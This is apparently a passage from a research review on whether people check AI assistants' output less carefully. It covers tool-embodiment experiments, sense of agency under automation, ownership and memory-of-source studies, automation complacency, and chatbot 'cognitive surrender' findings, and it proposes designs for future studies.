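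The inner loop can even correct errors on its own. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) analyzed nearly 15,000 typing errors from 145 people and found that typists sometimes corrected them without being aware of it.

The consultant's hands could not detect the wrong growth rate, because they typed only a request for a report and never the figure itself. Only the outer loop could catch the error, and it works much less well for a growth rate the consultant has never seen than for a word like "sweat", which a typist knows how to spell. The brain monitors limbs well automatically because it issues the commands and can compare the results with them. A language model could come to feel as close as a limb without the brain monitoring it in this way.

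### When the mouse malfunctions

Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, tried to produce a moment Heidegger described, when a tool malfunctions and its user notices it again. Volunteers used a mouse to herd a dot that moved away from the pointer, while counting backward aloud by threes. About 30 seconds in, the software made the pointer jump around near its proper position for a few seconds, and then the mouse worked normally again.

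The first experiment tracked the hand movements of six students through disturbances of three seconds. Dotov and colleagues added up the hand's accelerations into a running total, cut the total into windows of *n* samples, and removed the straight-line trend from each. They then measured how the typical remaining fluctuation, *F*(*n*), grew with the length of the window:

*F*(*n*) ∝ *n*^α

If successive movements are unrelated, α is 0.5, and windows four times as long show twice the fluctuation. If α is 1, they show four times the fluctuation, because patterns in the movement persist over long stretches. Dotov and colleagues take a value above 0.5 as a sign that hand and mouse are working as a single system. α was above 0.5 throughout, but it dropped to just above 0.5 during the disturbance.

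They had aimed to show a clean break between two states but found only a dip. They argue that a dip fits Heidegger's account, since a misbehaving tool is still partly usable. A simpler explanation is that the pointer was jumping at random and people were correcting for the jumps, which would have made their hand movements more random whether or not the mouse had been part of the user. A later study in the same tradition, *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems*, found similar long-range patterns when people used a rod and an electronic sensing device, with no change as they gained practice. What the measure detects therefore doesn't seem to require the year of daily use behind the consultant's closeness to the assistant.

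In the second experiment, the nine people in the analysis counted more slowly during the six-second disturbance, and their counting recovered afterwards. Dotov and colleagues infer that the mouse had drawn attention away from the counting, but acknowledge that they measured attention only indirectly. They excluded two people who stopped counting and never restarted, so the average probably understates the disruption.

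Even on the most generous reading, these results give little reassurance that people will notice an AI's mistakes. The mouse users knew where the pointer should go, so they could see at once when it went somewhere else. The consultant asked for a growth rate without knowing what it should be. A wrong figure looks the same as a right one and arrives just as quickly, so the tool doesn't seem broken. The consultant would notice a frozen window immediately, but that wouldn't show whether the figures were right. The consultant noticed the problem only when the client complained, after the stock had been ordered.

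### Sense of agency under automation

A rake does nothing unless someone moves it, but automated systems take over part of the action, and psychologists have studied how this affects the sense of agency. One measure is people's estimate of the time between an action and its effect. Acting voluntarily seems to shorten this estimate, so many researchers take a longer one as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

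Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure in a flight simulator. Thirteen people with no particular expertise in flying supervised an aircraft and steered it away from others in its path. At the lowest level of automation, they chose a new heading, dialed it in and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level, the software chose the heading. At the third, it also dialed in the heading, and participants only pressed the button. At the highest level, the software did everything while they watched. After a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message reported whether the conflict was resolved, and participants estimated the delay. At the end of each block, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they had caused the maneuver.

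With each step up in automation, people judged the delay to be longer and said they had caused less. The correlation between the two measures, calculated separately for each person, averaged −0.84. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because each correlation rests on four points, and two measures that both change steadily with automation will usually correlate strongly.

The time estimates may not measure only agency. Berberian and colleagues treat them as a measure of agency, but *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the same result as also showing that automation weakens people's perception of the causal link between an action and its effect. People could perceive that link less clearly and still feel just as strongly that the action was theirs. The highest level of automation involved no keypress, so participants timed the delay from a green light and a sound.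 This can't explain the differences among the three lower levels, which all ended in a keypress, but it makes the change from the third level to the highest hard to interpret. Automation also made no reliable difference at the shortest delay, although other studies had found that the illusion weakened as delays grew longer. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the best delay depends on the task.

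The direct ratings are easier to interpret, and they were fairly accurate, since people who did less said they had caused less. A weaker sense of agency can therefore be accurate, but it becomes an error if a person who could still have stepped in feels that the outcome had nothing to do with them.

On vigilance, this research points to a danger almost opposite to the one claimed. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes a proposal that operators cope badly with failures partly because they have lost the sense of agency over the equipment. It gives the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447 as cases that suggest operators may be unable to retake control. On this view, the trouble starts when operators feel that other people, or nobody, is running the system. If self-extension keeps the sense of agency high, it might help. Berberian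 and colleagues left the link between the sense of agency and performance for future research, so their experiment doesn't show whether it does.

Something similar may hold for blame. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, cite evidence that when people see an AI system as more of an agent, their own sense of agency tends to fall, even if their actual control is unchanged, and they tend to shift responsibility to the AI. This evidence is about AI that seems like someone else, so it gives no reason to expect the same shift in people to whom AI seems like part of themselves.

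### From the rake to the language model

When a rake slips or falls short of the food, the monkey sees this immediately. A language model can fail in a way a rake can't, by producing false statements, and the first sign that one is false may come weeks later or never. For vigilance, this is the biggest difference between the two tools, and it remains however close the user feels to the model.

The bodily changes themselves probably don't carry over to language models. In *Proprioception Is Necessary for Body Schema Plasticity*, Cardinali, Brozzoli and colleagues (2016) studied a patient who had lost proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, in the right arm. They concluded that a tool can't alter the brain's map of the body without proprioception. The tool itself may not need to be present. In *Tool use imagery triggers tool incorporation in the body schema*, people who only imagined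 using a tool reached differently afterwards. But they were imagining an arm movement, whereas typing a prompt moves the fingers in the same way whatever the model then writes.

Weser and Proffitt (2019), in *Tool Embodiment*, identify another condition for embodiment that chatbots don't meet. They used the rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that their hidden hand is nearer to a fake hand than it is, and put a tool in both the real hand and the fake one. The shift occurred only when the tool's action matched the hand's, as when a pinching grip works a tool that pinches. Typing a one-line request to get a ten-page report is a very poor match. Autocomplete, which finishes a word someone is already typing, is a closer one, so if any writing tool is embodied in this way, autocomplete is a better candidate than a chatbot.

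Smartphones may be an exception. *Body Schema plasticity of the arm*, a review of 34 papers, mentions a proposal that the brain can include a phone in its map of the body even though the phone doesn't lengthen any limb. But this would apply to the physical phone, and wouldn't make an answer on the screen feel like the user's own thought.

Other findings don't depend on extending a limb and could carry over to AI. People may judge who made an error by what appears on the screen. They may pay little attention to a tool that runs smoothly, and feel less responsible as it does more of the work. Active use may matter too, since holding the rake was not enough for the monkeys. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt more agency when they had more options to choose from. A consultant who steers the assistant through dozens of small choices might therefore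 feel closer to it than one who delegates the whole report. But the first consultant also reads more of the text and has more chances to spot a wrong figure, so comparing the two would confuse the effect of closeness with that of reading more.

The typing experiment would be fairly easy to adapt. Researchers could ask people to write a report with an assistant, secretly change some figures in both the participants' and the assistant's sentences, and track participants' eyes as they reread the draft. A longer look at a wrong figure would be the equivalent of the slowed fingers. Afterwards the researchers would ask participants who had made each mistake. People usually remember something of what they wrote themselves, but they have no such memory of the assistant's sentences, however much the assistant feels like part of them. They should therefore look longer at altered figures in their own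 sentences than at those in the assistant's.

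## Experiments on how people judge what is their own

The idea that people would be lenient toward an assistant that feels like part of them assumes that they are lenient toward themselves. Psychologists have tested whether people judge their own work leniently and whether they mistake outside information for their own, but mostly in separate experiments.

### Rejecting one's own argument

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) got people to evaluate their own arguments while believing that someone else had written them. In the online study, 237 people in the United States answered five logic puzzles, choosing from five options each time and explaining their choice. Right afterwards they saw each puzzle again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and explanation, supposedly from another participant, and could change their mind.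 On the fourth puzzle, the reminder showed an answer the participant had not chosen, and the "other participant's" answer and explanation were the participant's own.

When the researchers described the trick at the end, 53 percent of participants said they had noticed it. Among those who had not, 56 percent rejected their own explanation and kept an answer they had never given. This group rejected 66 percent of their explanations for wrong answers and 41 percent of those for right ones. A second experiment, with 174 people, gave nearly the same results. In that one, 46 percent noticed the trick, and the others rejected 58 percent of their own explanations (69 percent for wrong answers and 43 percent for right ones).

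The second experiment also tested how critical people are while they write an explanation. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then explained it and could revise it. Only 23 of 164 changed their answer to the puzzle that the researchers would later manipulate, and participants were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13 percent) as a wrong one (17 percent). So simply seeing a puzzle twice didn't make people better at it. Such an improvement had been a possible explanation of the first experiment's results.

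The researchers excluded everyone who claimed to have noticed that an explanation was their own, since anyone who recognized it wasn't judging it as a stranger's. Only 32 percent of those who claimed this in the first experiment could say which puzzle it was, so the exclusion was broad and the people who remained had very probably been fooled. But it also made the remaining group less typical. Participants noticed 64 percent of the time when their first answer was right and 41 percent of the time when it was wrong, so those who remained had more bad arguments to reject.

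That imbalance matters little. In the remaining group, 41 percent had answered correctly, compared with about 53 percent of the full sample, but adjusting for this lowers the rejection rate only from 56 to about 53 percent. A bigger problem is that people who noticed may also have been more attached to their arguments. If all of them would have accepted their own explanation when told it was a stranger's, the rejection rate for the whole sample would have been about 26 percent in the first experiment and 30 percent in the second. The experiments therefore show that many people, but not necessarily most, will reject an argument they made minutes earlier.

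This result is also hard to apply to AI because the trick changed both who seemed to have written the argument and what participants believed their own answer was, so they were reading an argument against "their" position. Trouche and colleagues themselves think people go easy on any argument whose conclusion they share, including other people's. Participants were also better at rejecting bad arguments, but whenever a participant's real answer was wrong, the false reminder showed the right one. Some may have recognized the right answer without finding the flaw in their explanation.

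Other work also suggests that the source of an argument may matter less than whether people agree with it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people evaluated equally strong arguments said to come from either highly trusted or highly distrusted sources. The source did not seem to affect their evaluations. If agreement matters more, feeling that an assistant is part of oneself may make no difference.

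### Liking one's own work and missing its errors

The best-known research on ownership measures how much people like what they own. James Beggan (1992) found that people rated an ordinary object as more attractive once it belonged to them, which psychologists call the mere ownership effect. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) found that people who had assembled a plain storage box bid an average of $0.78 for it, compared with an average of $0.48 among people who received the same box ready-made. They named this the IKEA effect. In another of their experiments, people valued their own amateur origami almost as highly as other people valued origami by experts.

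These results provide little evidence about vigilance, because someone can overvalue a wobbly box and still notice that it wobbles. The origami experiment is more relevant, since the makers seemed not to see flaws that were obvious to everyone else, but it measured how much people would pay rather than which flaws they could find.

The IKEA effect also comes from labor, so it gives little reason to expect attachment to a report that took one line to request. Consistent with this, *Who Owns the Text?* found that both forms of AI assistance lowered people's sense of owning a text, by 1.03 and 0.85 points on the rating scale, and that personalization restored only 0.43 points. But ownership also has sources other than effort. In the survey behind *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), 42 percent of respondents were sure they could have done a task without AI when they felt strong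 ownership of it, compared with 63 percent when they felt little ownership. Some people may therefore feel most ownership where they are least able to check the AI's work.

Studies of advice measure accuracy. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, then showed them another person's estimate and let them revise their own. People gave their own estimate more weight than the adviser's, which the researchers called egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's. If so, people might discount an AI assistant's answers less when it explains them, even if they don't feel that the assistant is part of themselves.

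Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. This suggests a test that doesn't require logic puzzles. Catching one error should make people much warier of an assistant they treat as an adviser, but they might dismiss the same error as a slip if they treat the assistant as part of themselves.

Proofreading studies measure error detection directly. Daneman and Stainton (1993) found that students were worse at spotting errors in their own essays than in other people's. The usual explanation is that writers know what is coming and read what they meant to write. This wouldn't apply to an assistant's draft, however close the assistant feels, because the consultant doesn't know what the next sentence says. It might apply to passages the consultant has rewritten several times. The consultant would then miss the error in the growth rate because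 they knew the passage too well, and would miss it just as easily if a colleague had supplied the figure.

### Looking things up and feeling knowledgeable

People sometimes treat outside information as if they had known it all along. Fisher describes nine experiments, published with Goddu and Keil in 2015, in which people considered questions such as how a zipper works. Half looked up the answers online, and half received the same answers directly. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without help. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, even when they had found nothing useful.

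*We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge* (Reynolds, 2021) summarizes eight studies that Adrian Ward published in 2021. After answering ten general knowledge questions, people who had used Google rated their own memory more highly than people who had answered unaided. They also expected to do better on a second test without Google, but didn't. The effects on memory ratings and predictions appeared with questions of medium difficulty. Easy questions produced neither effect, and hard ones changed only the predictions, perhaps because people can tell more clearly whether they know the answer when a question is very easy or very hard.

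Two of Ward's experiments bear most directly on the boundary between a person and a tool. In one, people who wrote down their own answer before searching were afterward less confident in their memory than people who had searched as usual. In the other, people answered questions from memory and with either Google or a direct link to the relevant Wikipedia page, and later identified where each answer had come from. Google users were far more likely than Wikipedia users to credit their own memory with something they had found online. Both groups had used the internet, so the difference came from how they reached the information.

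It is less clear that these people felt the internet was part of them. In another of Ward's experiments, described in PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, people who were led to believe they had scored well were as confident as Google users. Google may therefore raise confidence partly by giving people a good score that they take credit for. *Too humble for words* cites studies in which people thought they could explain a natural phenomenon better if they heard that experts understood it. Hardly anyone feels that unnamed experts are part of their own mind, so a source can raise people's confidence without feeling like part of them.

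The replication record is fairly good but not uniform. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments that compared people who searched for explanations with people who only read the same ones. Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem With and Without Access to Search*, found that the same 164 students rated themselves higher when they had search tools than when they did not. They also describe an experiment by Hamilton and Yao in which a familiar search tool or device raised ratings more than an unfamiliar one, which may also be relevant to people who have used one assistant daily for a year. However, Bittner and Storm (2021), in the conference poster *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*,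 found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge.

Some of the higher self-ratings may also be justified. Lew and Flanagin (2024) found that web searches gave people a stronger feeling of knowing the answer, which made them think they were better at finding information. Somebody who has just found several answers online has some grounds for thinking they can find more. A person who overrates their memory might also still spot a false search result, but these experiments did not test this.

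Unlike search engines, AI assistants may not raise people's ratings of their own cognitive ability. In *Mind or Machine?*, Hamilton, Ward and Yao (2025) found no such rise when people looked up information through a digital agent. In a second experiment, a humanized agent seemed to lower those ratings compared with a non-humanized agent or with thinking alone. They conclude that conversation appears to clarify the boundary between what people know and what they look up.

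This is evidence against assuming that findings about search engines also apply to chatbots, and it comes partly from Ward, whose earlier studies had supported the idea of a blurred boundary. An assistant that converses seems like someone else, but these were short experiments, and a year of daily use might wear that impression away. The result also leaves open whether users more easily mistake software that doesn't converse, such as autocomplete, for their own memory.

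### Remembering who had the idea

People may still forget which ideas came from an assistant even if they don't feel that it is part of them. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The AI Memory Gap*. They had 184 people propose five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then write a sentence about each solution. People did half of the proposing and half of the writing with a chatbot, covering all four combinations. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognized, they said whether they had used AI to come up with the idea and whether they had used it to write the sentence.

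| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had written their own sentence about an AI idea, they claimed the idea as their own 62 percent of the time, a higher error rate than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The test showed only the sentences, so people probably recognized their own wording and assumed the idea was theirs too. Their confidence in these answers averaged 80 out of 100 and was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

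Some of them may have been partly right. In the AI condition, people could enter an idea only by pasting text from the chatbot and deleting words, so an idea that someone had suggested to the chatbot and then pasted back would have counted as AI-assisted.

People also made the opposite mistake. When the chatbot had written up a person's own idea, that person credited AI with helping to produce the idea 36 percent of the time. Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, and estimated that people remembered the source of 39 percent of the ideas they recognized and 62 percent of the sentences. When people guessed, they tended to credit themselves with the ideas and AI with the sentences.

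Errors of memory can therefore shift blame toward the user as well as away from them. If the consultant puts the assistant's growth rate into their own words and the client complains a week later, the consultant may remember misreading the table and take the blame for the assistant's error. If the assistant instead wrote up the consultant's own bad idea, the consultant may sincerely blame the assistant. Zindulka and colleagues mention the first possibility, and also warn that people who misremember AI content as their own may think a document is more reliable than it is.

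The researchers didn't test whether this confusion makes people miss more errors, measure how close participants felt to the chatbot, or compare it with a human partner. Earlier studies found that people also unknowingly claim other people's ideas after brainstorming together, so the confusion doesn't show that people are especially likely to treat AI's ideas as their own. The delay also matters. A consultant who reviews a draft ten minutes after requesting it will know where it came from, but may have forgotten when returning to it a week later or reusing a paragraph from last quarter's report.

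*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* cites an experiment in which people who worked AI suggestions into a text by hand felt more ownership of it than people whose software inserted them automatically. But working a suggestion in by hand also means reading it, which gives people a chance to catch errors. A study of how rewording affects vigilance would therefore have to count errors caught during the rewriting as well as those missed afterwards.

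### Whether AI output gets lenient treatment

These experiments make it plausible that people would judge AI output less critically if they had come to think of it as their own. The argument still has a gap, because people can misremember an idea as their own without being willing to defend it. A direct test would show people the same AI output, labeled either as theirs or as the AI's, and compare how many errors they catch under each label.

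*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) comes closest to such a test. Participants made decisions that could reflect biases such as those of race, gender or age. They then saw decisions presented either as their own or as those of an algorithm trained on their decisions. They saw more bias in the decisions attributed to the algorithm, even when the two sets were identical, and were more likely to correct them. This is good evidence that presenting decisions as people's own can make them less likely to correct flaws in those decisions.

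This experiment doesn't settle the question about AI, since the decisions were originally the participants' own. Few people like to admit to racial bias, so participants had a reason to be lenient that a consultant checking a growth rate wouldn't have. The label also identified who had made the decisions, whereas the consultant can know that the assistant produced the 13 percent figure and still feel that the assistant is part of how they think.

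Other relabeling experiments are less relevant. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites work by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred academic texts labeled as human-written to identical texts labeled as AI-generated. That work compares AI with another person, not with oneself, and it measures preference. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison, but in language models. A model that could see its earlier answer tended to stick to it. When the researchers told the model that the answer came from a different model, this tendency disappeared. It changed its answer 33.2 percent of the time when the earlier answer was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden. The same design would work with people, but this result doesn't show how they would behave.

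Researchers could make the labels believable by using the confusion that Zindulka and colleagues found. People would draft a report with an assistant and return a week later to proofread it. The software would label some of the assistant's figures "you entered this" and others "the assistant entered this", with errors planted at the same rate in both sets. The analysis should include people who see through a label, because excluding them would bring back the problem in Trouche and colleagues' experiments. A separate group would see correct labels after a session designed to make the assistant feel more like part of them. If only the false labels reduced the number of errors caught, the cause would be mistaken authorship, not self-extension.

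Even if the leniency is real, it isn't always harmful, because people who treat AI as an outside adviser may give it too little weight. Suppose a person and an assistant each estimate a quantity, with independent errors that average out to zero. If the person gives the assistant's estimate a weight *w* between 0 and 1, then

expected squared error = (1 − *w*)² × person's squared error + *w*² × assistant's squared error

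If the person and the assistant are equally accurate, averaging their estimates halves the squared error. Giving the assistant's estimate a weight of 0.3, a plausible figure for someone who discounts advice, leaves 58 percent of the error. Accepting the assistant's estimate outright is no better than ignoring it. But if the assistant's squared error is only a quarter of the person's, accepting its estimate outright leaves 25 percent of the person's error, compared with 51 percent at a weight of 0.3. The best weight would be 0.8, which leaves 20 percent.

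The calculation works only if the person made their own estimate before seeing the assistant's. The consultant had not made one, and averaging would have been pointless anyway because the source table gave the exact figure.

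## Experiments on checking automated and AI output

Psychologists have studied for more than thirty years why people fail to check machines when they could. Most of their experiments used systems that nobody regards as part of themselves, such as cockpit monitors and fault alarms. Any effect of treating AI as part of oneself would have to be in addition to the drop in vigilance that these ordinary machines already cause.

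### How to make people complacent

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel themselves while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were missing far more of its failures. They detected about 33 percent, compared with about 82 percent among people whose routine kept changing.

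People whose only task was to watch for malfunctions caught them very efficiently, whatever the automated routine's record. A routine with constant reliability worsened detection only when people had other work to do at the same time. Some of these constant routines were consistently poor, so a good record can't be the whole reason people stopped looking. A routine whose reliability never changes may give people no reason to look again.

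Real failures are usually rarer than this, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) put only one failure in a half-hour session. Among people who were also steering and managing fuel, more caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied automation bias by giving some people in a flight simulation a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. These people missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted gauges that were always right. They did worse on the monitoring task than people who had no aid.

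In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people direct their attention. People attend to tasks that seem to need it, and an automated task that has been going well seems to need little. They may not look at a gauge, or may look without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice alone doesn't eliminate complacency.

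By then, researchers had begun to measure checking directly instead of inferring it from missed failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) recorded how much information 24 people looked up before accepting a computer's diagnosis of a fault. They looked up too little to verify the diagnosis, and those who checked least were the most likely to follow a wrong one, though not all of them did. Later work showed that people can monitor poorly even when monitoring is their only task. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car, people watching for hazards detected fewer as the drive went on, and reported high workload and stress. The decline looks more like fatigue than misplaced trust in the car.

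These experiments weren't designed to test self-extension. Participants became complacent even though they probably didn't feel that an engine monitor was part of them after 20 minutes.

### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in which participants could choose whether to consult a chatbot, as people usually can. Participants solved seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. The best-known puzzle of this kind asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is five cents, but ten cents comes to mind first. The chatbot, available beside the puzzles, ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

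In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. Across all the experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong accepted its answer 73.2 percent of the time. They overruled it and answered correctly 19.7 percent of the time, and overruled it but answered incorrectly 7.1 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call accepting these wrong answers "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny.

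| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 73.2 percent figure overstates the chatbot's effect. Its wrong answer was the one the puzzle already tempts people to give, and people without a chatbot got 54.2 percent of the puzzles wrong in the first experiment. That rose to 68.5 percent when the chatbot was wrong, an increase of 14.3 points. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8 percent of these puzzles. If it made no difference when they left it alone, it raised the error rate by about 27 points when they consulted it. They accepted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they were given, so probably only about a third of those acceptances replaced an answer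 they would have got right alone.

The experiments also measured what people accepted, not how closely they examined it. Someone might think carefully about the chatbot's explanation and still be misled. Checking the answer to a puzzle means solving it, whereas the consultant only had to compare two numbers, so the acceptance rate may not apply when checking is that easy.

People were more confident in their answers when they had access to the chatbot. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77.0 out of 100 with access and 65.3 without it. Accuracy, averaged over right and wrong chatbot answers, was only about 5.5 points higher with access, so the gain in accuracy justified roughly half of the extra confidence. In the third experiment, people rated each answer separately. Their confidence was 82.2 when the chatbot was available and 77.5 when it was not, and it was about the same whether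 the chatbot was right or wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The second experiment gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. It did not make people noticeably more willing to accept the chatbot's wrong answers, which they followed 72.3 percent of the time with the limit and 74.6 percent without it. But when they rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one less often. Shaw and Nave estimate that time pressure tripled the odds of surrendering to the chatbot relative to successfully overruling it, with a very wide margin of error (1.03 to 9.88 times). Much of that change may come from people running out of time to work out a better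 answer.

Payment and feedback had a clearer effect. In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They overruled 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group, and were also slightly more likely to follow its right ones. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their effects can't be separated. People may have tried harder, or they may have learned from the feedback that the chatbot was often wrong, which they otherwise had little way of knowing.

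Even the motivated people scored 18.7 points lower with a chatbot that gave wrong answers than with no chatbot, compared with a drop of 11.7 points in the control group. Motivated people scored higher without a chatbot, so their scores had more room to fall. The comparison is rough because each person attempted only one puzzle without a chatbot.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their reported trust may partly reflect how they had just behaved. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers.

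Shaw and Nave's theory places AI outside the self, and they do not list self-extension among their measures, although they write that someone who surrenders adopts the AI's judgment "as their own", which sounds like self-extension. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes surrender as deferring to outputs as judgments instead of evaluating them as claims. People can defer to an authority this way without feeling it is part of them.

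### Overestimating one's own score

A person who thinks they have done well has less reason to check. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test and access to ChatGPT. On average, people solved 13.0 problems but estimated that they had solved 16.5. They did better than an earlier group of 3,543 people who worked without AI and averaged 9.5, but slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, which averaged 13.7.

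*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release from the Finnish research institute HIIT, says that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question and often copied the question in and accepted the answer. The experiment required at least one prompt per problem, and participants sent 11,944 prompts for 4,920 problems, or about 2.4 each, so some people must have sent many more than one. The number of prompts is a poor measure of checking, because people can also check an answer by thinking about it.

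The overestimate may have little to do with AI. In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus for accurate estimates and added a group that worked without AI:

| Group | Problems solved | Own estimate | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People without AI overestimated their scores by just as much as people with it. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes the AI users' overestimate but doesn't mention that the others' was as large. AI also didn't make people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the person had been more confident in the right one about 62 percent of the time with AI and 61 percent without it. Guessing would give 50 percent.

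The weakest performers overrated themselves far more than the strongest did when working without AI, but the difference was smaller when they used it. People who reported more technical understanding of AI overrated themselves slightly more.

In the first experiment, 31 people described ChatGPT as a partner, with phrases such as "we did this". On average, they solved 13.1 problems and estimated that they had solved 18.2. The 145 people who said they had relied on it heavily solved 13.0 and estimated 16.8. The larger overestimate in the first group is suggestive, but Fernandes and colleagues did not regard these differences as showing an effect, and the groups are based on how people described themselves afterwards. Describing ChatGPT as a partner also means treating it as someone else, rather than as part of oneself. If the difference is real, it might come from enjoying the collaboration.

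### Low checking without self-extension

These experiments suggest several ordinary reasons why people check so little, and most correspond to a term in the rule for when a check is worthwhile. For example, a check seems to prevent little harm when errors seem unlikely, and it takes time away from any other work that is waiting.

| Explanation | Why people check less | What should bring checking back |
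| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | The system's record makes errors seem unlikely | News that it fails more often |
| Workload | Other tasks take up attention | Removing the other tasks |
| Effort saved | Checking takes almost as long as doing the work | A quicker way to check |
| Trust | AI in general seems more competent than oneself | Evidence of how this system does on this task |
| Self-extension | The output feels like one's own thought | Making the system feel separate, with all else unchanged |

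The first four can apply to software that someone has just started using. They are also enough to explain why, after a year, the consultant might rarely open the source table. The assistant has usually been right, the consultant is busy, and opening tables takes time.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people used AI on 47 percent of a set of tasks, although on average they had said they would use it on 33 percent. The tasks included sums such as 27 + 56, and there was no evidence that AI saved time or effort. The effort explanation therefore needs a qualification, because people may be responding to a saving they expect or acting from habit. Habitual use would fit the idea that AI has become part of how someone thinks, but it doesn't establish it, because people also form habits with things that play no part in their thinking, such as elevators.

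*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to monitor their thinking. This could happen with any well-written answer, whoever seems to have produced it.

### What self-extension would have to add

An experiment can show that self-extension affects checking only if it finds a difference that the other explanations don't predict. The reaction to errors, already suggested as a test, could provide one. Suppose one group regards an assistant as an adviser and another feels that it is part of them. Both groups check 20 percent of its figures, then learn that its error rate has risen from 1 to 5 percent. If the first group raised its checking to 60 percent and the second only to 30 percent, neither the assistant's record nor the effort of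 checking could explain the gap. A study that compared only the starting rates would have found no difference.

In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, the effect of a steady routine disappeared when monitoring was the only task. Researchers could likewise give people only the checking to do, with the source table already open beside the draft. If those who feel that an assistant is part of them still check less, competing tasks and effort are not the reason.

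Researchers could also have consultants review the same draft, with the same planted errors, after telling them that either their own assistant or a colleague's identical copy wrote it. The consultants would know that both assistants are equally accurate. If they caught fewer errors when they believed their own assistant wrote the draft, familiarity with this kind of software couldn't explain the difference, but psychological ownership still could, since they would also think of the assistant as "mine".

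Trust is harder to control for because self-extension could reduce checking by raising trust. Removing the influence of trust statistically would then hide a real effect. Researchers could vary self-extension at random to measure its total effect, then estimate how much of that effect remained among people whose trust had not changed. The second estimate would be less secure because trust was not assigned at random. If self-extension reduces checking entirely through trust, accurate information about the assistant's errors might be enough to correct the problem.

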